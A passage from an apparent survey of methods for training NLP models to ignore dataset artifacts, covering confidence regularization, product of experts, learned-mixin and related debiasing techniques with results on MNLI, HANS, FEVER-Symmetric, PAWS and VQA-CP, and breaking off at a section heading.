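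Confidence regularization gives every example full weight but changes the training target. Where the artifact alone is enough to find the correct label, the main model learns to be less confident in that label. The reasoning is that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a model relies less on an artifact that cannot make it confident.

### Soft labels from a teacher

The method starts with a frozen bias-only model, like the earlier methods, and then has three steps:

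1. Train an ordinary model on the training data. This is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on every training example and flatten its probabilities, more strongly the better the bias-only model does on that example. The result is a soft label, which spreads the probability over several labels instead of putting it all on one.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture as the teacher on the soft labels. This is the main model, and the other two have no further use.

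If p̂(k) is the teacher's probability for label k, the soft label is

s(k) = p̂(k)^(1 − β) / Σⱼ p̂(j)^(1 − β)

where β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, written b(y) until now. The main model's loss is the cross-entropy with this target:

L = −Σₖ s(k) log p(k)

Raising the probabilities to the power 1 − β is the same as multiplying the teacher's logits by 1 − β. At β = 0.9, for example, the differences between the logits shrink to a tenth.

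Suppose the correct label is contradiction and the teacher gives entailment 0.02, neutral 0.03 and contradiction 0.95. The soft label depends on β as follows:

| β | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An example whose hypothesis contains "not" might have a β of 0.9, because the bias-only model can predict the label from that word. If the bias-only model misclassifies a contradiction, β might be 0.1, and the teacher's prediction hardly changes.

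Unless β = 1, flattening preserves the teacher's ranking of the labels. A main model that matched the flattened labels perfectly would therefore give the same answer as the teacher on every training example. The product of experts does not guarantee this, even in theory.

The artifact still loses most of its predictive value. In the earlier example, 100 pairs have "not" in the hypothesis, of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 each time. A model that used only the "not" would learn the average of the targets. For entailment, neutral and contradiction, that average is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 with the original labels, but about 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38 with the soft labels. Contradiction remains the best guess by a small margin, and the model has to use the rest of the pair to do better.

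The gradient has the usual form, p(k) − s(k). For one of the 90 contradictions, the gradient on the contradiction logit depends on how confident the main model already is. A negative gradient again means the training step raises the logit.

| Main model's probability for contradiction | Ordinary | Product | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

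Although this example keeps its full weight, its gradient at the start of training is no larger than with the product. Once the main model is confident, the product barely changes it, while confidence regularization pushes its confidence back towards 0.42.

The fixed soft label is also relevant to the way example weights lose their effect during very long training. With a soft label of 0.42, the loss is lowest at a small, finite margin between the logits, and further training on that example does not push the margin past that point. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and it does not guarantee that accuracy on a challenge set would also hold up.

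The formula has a weakness that the earlier methods do not share. The main model is not trained directly on the correct label, which affects its target only through β and the teacher's training. Suppose the correct label is entailment, the hypothesis contains "not", and the teacher wrongly gives contradiction 0.95. If the bias-only model gives entailment only 0.05, β is 0.05 and the soft label still puts about 0.94 on contradiction. Training on this example then reinforces the artifact it could have corrected. How often this happens depends on how well the teacher has fitted the training data.

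Training a model on another model's probabilities is an established technique called knowledge distillation, or self-distillation when the two models have the same architecture. Label smoothing, also established, softens the targets by the same amount for every example. Confidence regularization is new in using the bias-only model to set the amount for each example. Utama and colleagues compute the soft labels once, before training the main model, and their method adds no setting like the exponent of debiased focal loss or the penalty strength of learned-mixin. They consider this an advantage because most challenge sets come without separate data for tuning.

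### MNLI, with two different artifacts

Utama and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, as both teacher and main model. They ran each experiment five times because accuracy outside the training distribution varies a lot between runs. For each bias, every method used the same bias-only model. The word-overlap model was a small classifier with Clark and colleagues' overlap features, and the hypothesis-wording model was a recurrent network that read only the hypothesis. They could not tune learned-mixin, so they kept its default penalty strength, 0.03 on MNLI, and it may look somewhat worse here than it would if tuned for these bias-only models.

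The table gives accuracy after training against word overlap. The first column is MNLI's matched development data.

| Training | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 | 77.5 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Product | 82.8 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

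Confidence regularization gains 8.0 points on HANS, as much as the product, and loses nothing on MNLI, where the product loses 1.5 points. Its HANS scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points compared with 2.6 for the product. Nearly all of the gain is on subsequences and constituents, while accuracy on the lexical-overlap part improves by less than a point.

The gain came only partly from BERT answering "entailment" less often. On non-entailment pairs in the subsequence part, accuracy was 5.6% with ordinary training, 36.0% with the product and 43.0% with confidence regularization. Given the overall accuracy on subsequences, this implies that the model still recognized roughly 90% of the entailments, down from nearly all. BERT therefore became better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, though it still misclassified more than half of the non-entailments.

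Against the wording of the hypothesis, the method is less effective:

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard (matched) | MNLI-hard (mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Product | 83.5 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.6 | 78.3 | 77.3 |

Confidence regularization gains about 1.5 points on each hard subset, half as much as the product. But its accuracy on the ordinary development data is 0.3 points above ordinary training, while the product's is 0.8 points below. The paper reports only one run per method on MNLI's official test set, because submissions were limited, and the ranking there was less clear. Confidence regularization lost 0.5 points on the matched half and gained 0.9 on the mismatched half.

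### FEVER

For fact verification, the bias-only model was a small classifier over the word vectors of the claim. Utama and colleagues tested on two versions of FEVER-Symmetric. They also included Schuster and colleagues' weights, which are based on phrase counts.

| Training | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
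| Product | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Phrase-count weights | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

Confidence regularization was the only method that improved accuracy on FEVER itself. It gained 2.6 and 1.8 points on the two challenge sets, similar to the other methods, and the differences among the best methods were within the variation between runs. The older phrase-count weights did slightly better on both challenge sets and lost only 0.3 points on FEVER, so confidence regularization has only a small advantage over them.

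All of these gains are small compared with the nearly 10 points that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained on FEVER-Symmetric with their product of experts. They used a different bias-only model, however, so the training methods can't be compared directly from these results.

### Distillation, weighting and the two together

Confidence regularization replaces the original labels with a teacher's probabilities and flattens those probabilities according to the artifact. To separate the effects of these two changes, Utama and colleagues trained one model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities. They trained another on the original labels, weighting each example by the flattened probability of its correct label.

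| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Distillation alone | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting alone | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Each part helps by itself, and the full method gains slightly more than the two parts added together. But the reweighting is very mild. In the worked example, the weights would be 0.42 at β = 0.9 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, a ratio of about 2. Clark and colleagues' weight of 1 − β gives a ratio of 9, and their version reached 69.2% on HANS and lost 0.7 points on MNLI. The ablation shows that this weak form of reweighting is not enough, but it is only weak evidence about reweighting in general.

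The gain from distillation alone is more surprising, because the teacher is an ordinary BERT that does badly on HANS and its unflattened probabilities contain no information from the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues attribute the gain to distillation's regularizing effect. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) casts doubt on how general the gain is. It compares models of many sizes trained with and without distillation, using ordinary training and eight methods against artifacts, though not confidence regularization. On text, distillation changed average accuracy outside the training distribution by at most about a point in either direction. It raised in-distribution accuracy and made the models more confident, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the added confidence hurts accuracy on unusual data. If they are right, flattening matters more than the 2020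 ablation suggests, because it counteracts the added confidence.

### Calibration

Because the method regularizes confidence, Utama and colleagues also measured calibration. To calculate the expected calibration error, one groups a model's predictions by the probability of the chosen label, then averages the differences between each group's mean probability and its share of correct answers. With an error of zero, for example, the model would be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.80.

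| Data | Ordinary | Product | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9.0 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 8.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 |

Part of this improvement is expected, because soft labels bring an overconfident model's probabilities closer to its accuracy whether or not it relies on artifacts. The predictions on HANS are better evidence. On non-entailment pairs from the subsequence part, the model trained with confidence regularization was less confident overall, and its confident answers were more likely to be right. Low confidence could therefore give users some warning about pairs with high overlap.

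### A rerun with a general-purpose bias-only model

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, again trained BERT-base with all the methods against a single bias-only model, this time TinyBERT. TinyBERT is a small pretrained network that read the whole input and was not restricted to any known artifact. The Scramble Test in the table is a challenge set for SNLI that changes the word order.

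| Test data | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.16 | 82.56 | 81.62 | 84.15 |
| HANS | 61.22 | 66.18 | 67.27 | 64.89 |
| SNLI | 90.61 | 86.44 | 83.69 | 90.56 |
| Scramble Test | 72.74 | 80.30 | 79.51 | 83.21 |
| FEVER | 87.06 | 83.45 | 82.23 | 85.31 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.53 | 61.56 | 62.19 | 59.69 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.84 | 67.33 | 67.36 | 64.75 |

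The method again preserves accuracy on MNLI, and also on SNLI, where the product loses 7 points. But it no longer matches the product on HANS, and on FEVER it loses 1.8 points, whereas before it gained 0.6. Its lead on the Scramble Test is uncertain because results varied by 4 to 7 points between runs. The 2020 finding that the method preserves in-distribution accuracy therefore seems more dependable than the finding that it matches the product on challenge sets.

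Lyu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect artifacts from the main model's internal representation. After ordinary training on MNLI, such a classifier detected word overlap with 88.8% accuracy. After confidence regularization, it reached 93.3%, the highest of any method, and the same held for subsequences and negative words. The main model evidently keeps the information about the artifact and learns to make less confident predictions from it, as expected when a method changes only the targets.

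### Quora Question Pairs

The method failed on one task, paraphrase detection. Utama and colleagues trained on Quora Question Pairs with overlap features in the bias-only model and tested on the Quora part of PAWS. The table gives accuracy separately for duplicates (paraphrases) and non-duplicates.

| Training | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
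|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

After confidence regularization, BERT still labels four out of five non-duplicates in PAWS as duplicates. Product of experts gets half of them right, but it loses 26 points on PAWS duplicates and almost 8 on ordinary Quora duplicates, while confidence regularization loses 6 and 3. Duplicate detection is also the only task on which confidence regularization clearly lowers in-distribution accuracy.

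All three methods gain between 1.5 and 1.7 points of accuracy on non-duplicates for each point they lose on duplicates. Confidence regularization seems to differ mainly in making smaller changes to both. Utama and colleagues describe their result as a balance point, beyond which accuracy on non-duplicates could improve only if accuracy on duplicates fell. The figures do not show such a point, because confidence regularization has already lost accuracy on duplicates. Its smaller changes also give it lower overall accuracy, since non-duplicates are more common in PAWS. *DBR* lists an overall accuracy of 43.0% for confidence regularization, about 14 points below learned-mixin and reweighting. All three remain below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

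Much of the failure comes from the training data. Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the pairs, while the same kind of model is that confident on only 12% of MNLI. If the teacher gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.95, the soft label is 0.64 and 0.36 at β = 0.8, and 0.57 and 0.43 at β = 0.9. More than half of the training targets are therefore close to even, and Utama and colleagues suggest that they contain too little information for the main model to reach its full accuracy on Quora.

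That explains the in-distribution loss, but not why the product of experts, trained on the same skewed data, changes BERT's behavior on PAWS far more than confidence regularization does. A likely reason is how each method treats the exceptions, which are pairs of questions that share their words but differ in meaning. For these pairs, the product increases the gradient against "paraphrase" beyond that of ordinary training. Confidence regularization leaves the teacher's targets for them almost unchanged, and the many flattened targets for true paraphrases still lean slightly towards "paraphrase". If the teacher gets some of the exceptions wrong, the main model also copies those mistakes.

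To test whether the shortage of exceptions was the cause, Utama and colleagues moved 2,500 PAWS pairs into the training data in stages and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so. As they added pairs, ordinary training gradually became more accurate on non-duplicates and less accurate on duplicates. The product of experts exaggerated both changes, reaching 93% on non-duplicates but dropping to about 40% on duplicates. With all 2,500 pairs, confidence regularization had the best overall accuracy, at 77.05%. Ordinary training reached 71.63%, which is not much better than always answering "not a paraphrase".

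The 2,500 pairs are less than 1% of the combined training data, so the method needs few counterexamples to become useful. But someone has to collect them, and ordinary training already reached 85.0% with about 12,000 added pairs. Confidence regularization may therefore be most useful when a few hundred or a few thousand counterexamples are available and collecting more would be expensive.

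## What the gains cost in ordinary accuracy

Most methods so far have reduced in-distribution accuracy on at least some datasets. He et al. (2019) gave two reasons. First, the artifact does predict the label in ordinary test data, so a model that ignores it loses useful information, and no training method can avoid that. Second, the small gradients on easy examples leave the main model with less to learn from, which a better method might avoid.

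### Giving up a useful cue

In the earlier example of a hypothesis with "not", the content gives entailment a probability of 0.60 and the other labels 0.20 each, while the artifact gives contradiction 0.90. For such examples in data from the same source as the training data, "contradiction" is right about 82% of the time, but a perfectly debiased model answers "entailment", which is right about 14% of the time.

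The debiased model processed the content correctly. On data where "not" carries no information about the label, its answer would be right 60% of the time, while "contradiction" would be right only 20% of the time.

Ignoring the artifact lowers accuracy only when the content leaves some doubt. If the content gives entailment a probability above 0.90 and splits the rest evenly, it outweighs the "not", and both models predict "entailment". A main model that makes more confident predictions from the content should therefore lose less accuracy by ignoring the artifact.

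The experiments in which Clark and colleagues planted tokens in MNLI let us estimate the two losses in accuracy separately. Their model trained on randomized tokens had all the training data and no artifact to learn, so its accuracy shows how much is lost just by ignoring the token. If a debiased model scores lower than this on the test with randomized tokens, the additional loss has another cause. The table shows this comparison for learned-mixin with the entropy penalty, in percentage points.

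| Planted artifact | Cost of ignoring the token | Further shortfall of learned-mixin +H |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Excluder | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Dependent | 9.0 | 3.1 |

Most of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. The rest is an upper estimate of the damage from weaker training, because the model still relies slightly on the token. However, a planted token has no meaning, so a bias-only model that reads only the token cannot solve any example legitimately. Weaker training could do more harm with real artifacts, which overlap with the task.

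### Putting the bias-only model back

In a test on a real artifact, word overlap, Utama and colleagues multiplied the bias-only model's predictions back in after training. This restored BERT's accuracy on MNLI but also its failure on HANS.

They take this as evidence that the main model had too little incentive to learn the easy examples, but the other explanation fits the result at least as well. Training with the product teaches the main model to supply what the artifact does not, so multiplying the artifact's contribution back in should restore the best in-distribution answers, including "contradiction" in the example above. If BERT had also learned much less about language, a small classifier with a few overlap features could hardly have made up for it.

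However, the test cannot rule out that the training did some avoidable damage. Suppose BERT never learned to solve certain high-overlap entailments because their gradients were too small. The overlap model predicts "entailment" for these pairs anyway, so adding it back would hide BERT's failure to learn them. A better test would use ordinary pairs on which the bias-only model is uncertain. Ignoring the artifact does not lower accuracy on those pairs, so any loss would have to come from the training.

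The hard subset of MNLI comes close to such a test. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the bias-only model was TinyBERT, which read the whole input. The product lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Accuracy also fell on MNLI-hard, from 77.0% to 76.5%, although a model that doesn't rely on artifacts should improve there. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy to the product's loss, so that the easy examples counted again, raised MNLI-hard accuracy to 77.6%. The differences on MNLI-hard are small, with standard deviations of about half a point over six runs, but they suggest that the product alone left some useful training data unused.

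### Bringing the easy examples back

The same change to the loss function raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI to 83.3%, recovering about 60% of the lost accuracy. On HANS, accuracy on non-entailment pairs fell from 56.4% to 41.4%, while accuracy on entailment pairs rose from 81.1% to 94.5%. The overall HANS score fell by less than a point, but BERT had gone back to answering "entailment" more often, so some of the recovered MNLI accuracy probably came from relying on the artifact.

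Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, proposed bringing the easy examples back gradually, which they call annealing. At training step t, they replace the bias-only model's probabilities with

bₜ(k) = b(k)^α(t) / Σⱼ b(j)^α(t)

The exponent α(t) starts at 1 and falls linearly to a chosen final value. In the "not" example, b starts at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and becomes 0.16, 0.16 and 0.68 when α reaches 0.5. At α = 0, the bias-only model's predictions would be uniform, and training would be ordinary.

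Utama and colleagues warn that the main model may relearn the artifact late in training, and recommend a final annealing value close to 1. Their bias-only model was a BERT trained on a small random sample, which can capture several artifacts at once and therefore reduces the weight of more examples. In the figures *Learning from others' mistakes* lists, annealing the product raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 55.2% to 47.1%. With example reweighting, Utama and colleagues report that annealing raised the overall HANS score from 68.6% to 69.7%, so at least in that case the easy examples did no harm.

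### Does the main model solve the easy examples by the artifact?

Giving less weight to examples that a bias-only model can solve makes sense if the main model would otherwise learn the artifact from them, but the main model may solve them differently. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested whether it does on MNLI and FEVER, using two kinds of bias-only model, one that reads only part of the input and one that reads all of it but has limited capacity. For examples that the bias-only model solved, they compared its token attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, with those of an ordinary main model.

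In about a third to half of cases, the two models based their predictions on significantly different parts of the input. A manual check largely agreed with this estimate. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of every example the bias-only model solves wastes training data.

The finding is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because no models were retrained without the supposed waste. Attributions are also imperfect, since a main model that looks at different words might be comparing the two sentences properly or using another artifact. Even if it solves an example properly after ordinary training, a large gradient on that example early on could still have taught it the artifact.

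Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the idea into a training method. During training, they compute the cosine similarity ρ between the two models' attributions, which lies between 0 and 1. They then mix the product's loss with the ordinary cross-entropy:

L = ρ* L(product) + α (1 − ρ*) L(ordinary), where ρ* = ρ^(q(y)^β)

Here q(y) is the product's probability for the correct label, and α and β are fixed settings. Suppose β = 1 and the attributions differ, with ρ = 0.3. If the product gives the correct label a high probability, with q(y) = 0.95, then ρ* is 0.32 and the ordinary loss gets most of the weight. The main model then continues to learn from an example that would have little effect if it were trained through the product alone. If q(y) is only 0.10, ρ* is 0.89, so the product's strong correction against the artifact remains.

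On MNLI, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model, this method scored 82.8%, and it scored 68.1% on HANS. The plain product scored 81.1% and 68.0%. The method's 1.7-point gain on MNLI came with no loss on HANS, which suggests that at least that much of the plain product's loss in ordinary accuracy was avoidable. A fixed mixture of the two losses, without attributions, scored higher on MNLI (83.3%) but lower on HANS (66.6%). On FEVER, compared with a fixed mixture, attributions raised accuracy by 1.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lowered it by 0.6 points on ordinary data. The challenge-set results varied by about 2 points between runs, so chance could explain the 1.8-point gain.

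### Why stronger models lose less

How much accuracy the main model loses depends on how capable it and the bias-only model are. He and colleagues trained three main models with DRiFt, their version of the product, against three bias-only models. Each cell gives percent accuracy on MNLI, then on SNLI. The second column gives the bias-only model's accuracy.

| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable attention |
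|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 84.5 / 90.8 | 78.1 / 88.0 | 72.2 / 85.3 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 / 61.8 | 84.3 / 89.8 | 75.0 / 86.3 | 68.6 / 83.9 |
| Hand-crafted features | 65.4 / 76.7 | 81.7 / 86.5 | 68.9 / 79.2 | 58.8 / 75.0 |
| Words of both sentences, without order | 66.1 / 81.2 | 82.1 / 84.7 | 68.8 / 62.3 | 56.3 / 62.6 |

With the hand-crafted features, BERT loses 2.8 points on MNLI and the decomposable attention model loses 13.4. The latter ignores word order, so most of what it could learn is already captured by a bias-only model given the words of both sentences. BERT can still learn from word order and context. Despite its larger loss on MNLI, the decomposable attention model stayed close to chance on HANS, while BERT gained about 17 points there.

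Pretraining probably helps in two ways. It makes up for the small gradients on easy examples, which seems to be why BERT lost much less accuracy than InferSent with debiased focal loss. It also lets BERT predict more confidently from the content, so its answer depends on the artifact less often. These results don't show how much each effect contributes.

The losses are largest when the bias-only model takes all the words as input. Much of what that model learns is useful for the task, but the product makes the main model less likely to learn either this useful information or the artifact. ESIM's accuracy falls from 88.0% to 62.3%, even though it can use word order. Unlike the accuracy lost by ignoring a true artifact, this loss would also appear on new data, where word meanings are still useful.

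### Gains and losses across papers

The table shows percentage-point changes from ordinary training in the same paper. The main model is BERT unless the table gives another. The HANS gain for He and colleagues is calculated from their F1 scores.

| Challenge set | Method | Paper | Challenge set | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | product | He and colleagues | about +17 | −2.8 |
| HANS | product | Clark and colleagues | +5.5 | −1.3 |
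| HANS | product | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +4.4 | −0.3 |
| HANS | product | Utama and colleagues | +8.1 | −1.5 |
| HANS | product, rerun | Modarressi and colleagues | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| HANS | reweighting, γ = 1 | Clark and colleagues | +6.8 | −0.7 |
| HANS | debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +7.4 | −0.6 |
| HANS | debiased focal loss, rerun | Modarressi and colleagues | +3.3 | −0.8 |
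| HANS | learned-mixin +H | Clark and colleagues | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| HANS | confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | +8.0 | 0.0 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | product | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +9.8 | +0.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | product | Utama and colleagues | +3.8 | −2.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | product, rerun | Modarressi and colleagues | +7.8 | −0.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +7.5 | −2.9 |
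| FEVER-Symmetric | debiased focal loss, rerun | Modarressi and colleagues | +8.6 | −4.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| SNLI-hard | product | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| SNLI-hard | product, InferSent | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +4.8 | −3.9 |
| SNLI-hard | debiased focal loss, InferSent | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | +4.1 | −10.7 |
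| Adversarial SQuAD | learned-mixin +H, recurrent network | Clark and colleagues | +9.3 | −4.7 |
| PAWS | learned-mixin | *DBR* | +23.3 | −4.4 |

Rows from the same paper and challenge set usually share a baseline, a main model and a bias-only model, so they allow a fair comparison of methods.

Rows from different papers can't be compared this way. He and colleagues report a far larger gain on HANS than the other papers, 17 points, but their ordinary BERT scored only about 52% there, compared with 61% to 63% in the others. The papers also differ in their bias-only models, training lengths and methods of choosing settings. A point on HANS is also not equivalent to a point on PAWS, where ordinary BERT starts far below chance.

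The same method can give quite different results when other researchers run it. Modarressi and colleagues ran the published code for several methods with six random seeds. Their results differed widely from the reported figures, so they compared their method only with their own reruns. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts gained 4.4 points on HANS in the original paper but only 0.8 in the rerun, less than the variation between runs. The rerun reproduced much more of its large gain on FEVER-Symmetric.

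Copying results from one paper to another can also hide differences in the bias-only model. *DBR* lists MNLI accuracies of 80.7% for the product and 84.3% for learned-mixin, but the two results used different bias-only models. The 80.7% comes from the experiments with a BERT trained on a small random sample, and the 84.3% comes from Clark and colleagues' experiment with overlap features. The product scored 83.0% with those features, so the listed figures exaggerate how much more accuracy it loses than learned-mixin.

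A small loss of ordinary accuracy is not informative by itself. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a loss of only 0.2 points on SNLI, but its main results do not include accuracy on a challenge set. Despite the title, its method is a form of example reweighting, with weights of roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label. The method therefore reduces an example's weight when the bias-only model is confident, whether that model is right or wrong, and does not favor the counterexamples that could teach the main model to ignore the artifact.

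### When the trade is worth making

Whether a loss is acceptable depends on the data the model will meet in use. Suppose a method gains G points on data like the challenge set and loses L points on data like the training set. If a share u of the inputs in use resembles the challenge set, the method raises overall accuracy when

u > L / (G + L)

Using Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' figures, the share has to exceed 7% for debiased focal loss on HANS. It has to exceed 33% for learned-mixin with the penalty on Adversarial SQuAD, and 72% for InferSent with debiased focal loss on SNLI-hard. These thresholds are as uncertain as the gains used to calculate them. For the product on HANS, the threshold is 7% with the original figures and 44% with those from Modarressi and colleagues' rerun.

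Sentence pairs like those in HANS can fall well below the 7% threshold. In the MNLI training data, McCoy et al. found only 261 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, out of more than 390,000. Ordinary training is the better choice for a model that will only see more data of this kind. He et al. argue that this situation is unusual in practice, because the training data comes from crowd workers or selected texts, while the finished model's inputs come from users. Users may not share the workers' habit of negating a sentence to contradict it.

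A different dataset may still contain the artifact. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their SNLI models on other datasets, the methods brought no gain on MNLI, whose hypotheses came from a similar procedure. Before choosing a method, it therefore makes sense to run the bias-only model on a labeled sample of the data the main model will be used on. If the bias-only model is about as accurate on that sample as on the training data, removing the artifact will probably reduce accuracy. If it does no better than guessing, the artifact doesn't help prediction on that data, and the method's only drawback is the damage from weaker training.

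Average accuracy is also not always the right measure. If people can choose their inputs, they may learn to exploit an artifact, for example by wording false claims so that a fact checker accepts them, and such inputs may become more common. Losing a few points of ordinary accuracy to guard against them may then be reasonable, even if they are rare at first.

The restoration test suggests a compromise when both kinds of data occur and the source of each input is known. One could keep the bias-only model after training, multiply its predictions back in for inputs that resemble the training data, and use the main model alone for the rest. This would recover the accuracy lost by ignoring the artifact without training a second main model.

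## 2020 to 2022: doubts about the tests

A gain on a challenge set is worth weighing against a loss of ordinary accuracy only if the gain is real. From late 2019 on, several papers gave reasons to doubt such gains. Researchers had chosen settings using the test data, scores on HANS depended heavily on chance, and groups running nearly the same experiment got different results.

### Settings chosen on the test data

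Clark and colleagues chose the strength of learned-mixin's entropy penalty on their test sets, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the exponent γ on HANS. Both groups acknowledge this. Clark and colleagues would have preferred a development set that differed from the training data in a similar but not identical way to the test set, but none of their datasets had one. Choosing γ this way accounts for 2.7 of the 10.1 points gained on HANS.

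Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how much the choice of checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) can raise accuracy on challenge sets without any method against artifacts. They trained BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, then used 80% of each challenge set to pick the best checkpoint and the other 20% to test it. Picking the checkpoint on HANS instead of MNLI raised accuracy on the remaining HANS pairs from 61.6% to 64.3%, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with the 3.8 points that learned-mixin had gained with a penalty tuned on HANS. On SNLI-hard, selection made almost no difference (80.9% and 81.0%).

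Accuracy on MNLI during training correlated only weakly with accuracy on several of the challenge sets, so ordinary development data is a poor substitute for them when choosing a method's settings. Researchers who don't tune on the challenge sets therefore have little to guide that choice, which favors methods with no such settings.

### Random answers on VQA-CP

Tuning on the test data does more harm when the test rewards a trick. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that the answers in VQA-CP's training and test data have roughly inverse distributions, so a method can score well just by avoiding the common training answers. They demonstrated this with three deliberately simple methods:

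- Inverted guessing counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, then draws an answer at random, with rarer answers more likely. It ignores the image and all but the first few words of the question.
- Masking takes an ordinary trained model and forbids its first choice.
- Random-image training adds copies of the questions with the wrong images and penalizes the model for still finding the right answer. It resembles the swapped-premise method that Belinkov and colleagues had used on SNLI.

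The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test data by type of answer. The last column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training data.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Masking | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
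| Random images | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |
| Learned-mixin | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 48.78 | – |
| Learned-mixin +H | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 52.01 | – |

Random guessing beats learned-mixin on yes/no and number questions. It fails on the others only because they have too many possible answers. The shares of the three question types can be worked out from the table, and they imply that yes/no and number questions account for about 11.5 of the 13.2 points between ordinary training and learned-mixin with the penalty. On the remaining questions, where guessing is no help, the difference is 3 points. (The ordinary model here is a separate implementation, so these figures are approximate.)

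The entropy penalty can make the main model over-correct. On VQA-CP, over-correction raises the score, so anyone who tunes the penalty's strength on the test data will tend to choose a value that causes it.

Teney and colleagues also object to the usual check on in-distribution accuracy, which is to retrain the model on VQA v2. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly balanced, so a method that inverts the training distribution has little to invert there. Random-image training lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on the held-out training questions but by only 2.7 after retraining on VQA v2. Learned-mixin's nearly unchanged accuracy on VQA v2 is therefore weak evidence that the method preserves in-distribution accuracy.

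The same trick works on some text challenge sets. In SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard, the correct label is never the one the hypothesis-only classifier chose, so a model that avoids this label and guesses between the other two is right half the time instead of a third of the time. In PAWS, most pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" is right more often than not. HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are better protected. Reversing the overlap shortcut gives exactly 50% accuracy on HANS, and no rule that reads only the claim can beat chance on FEVER-Symmetric.

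### A hundred runs of BERT

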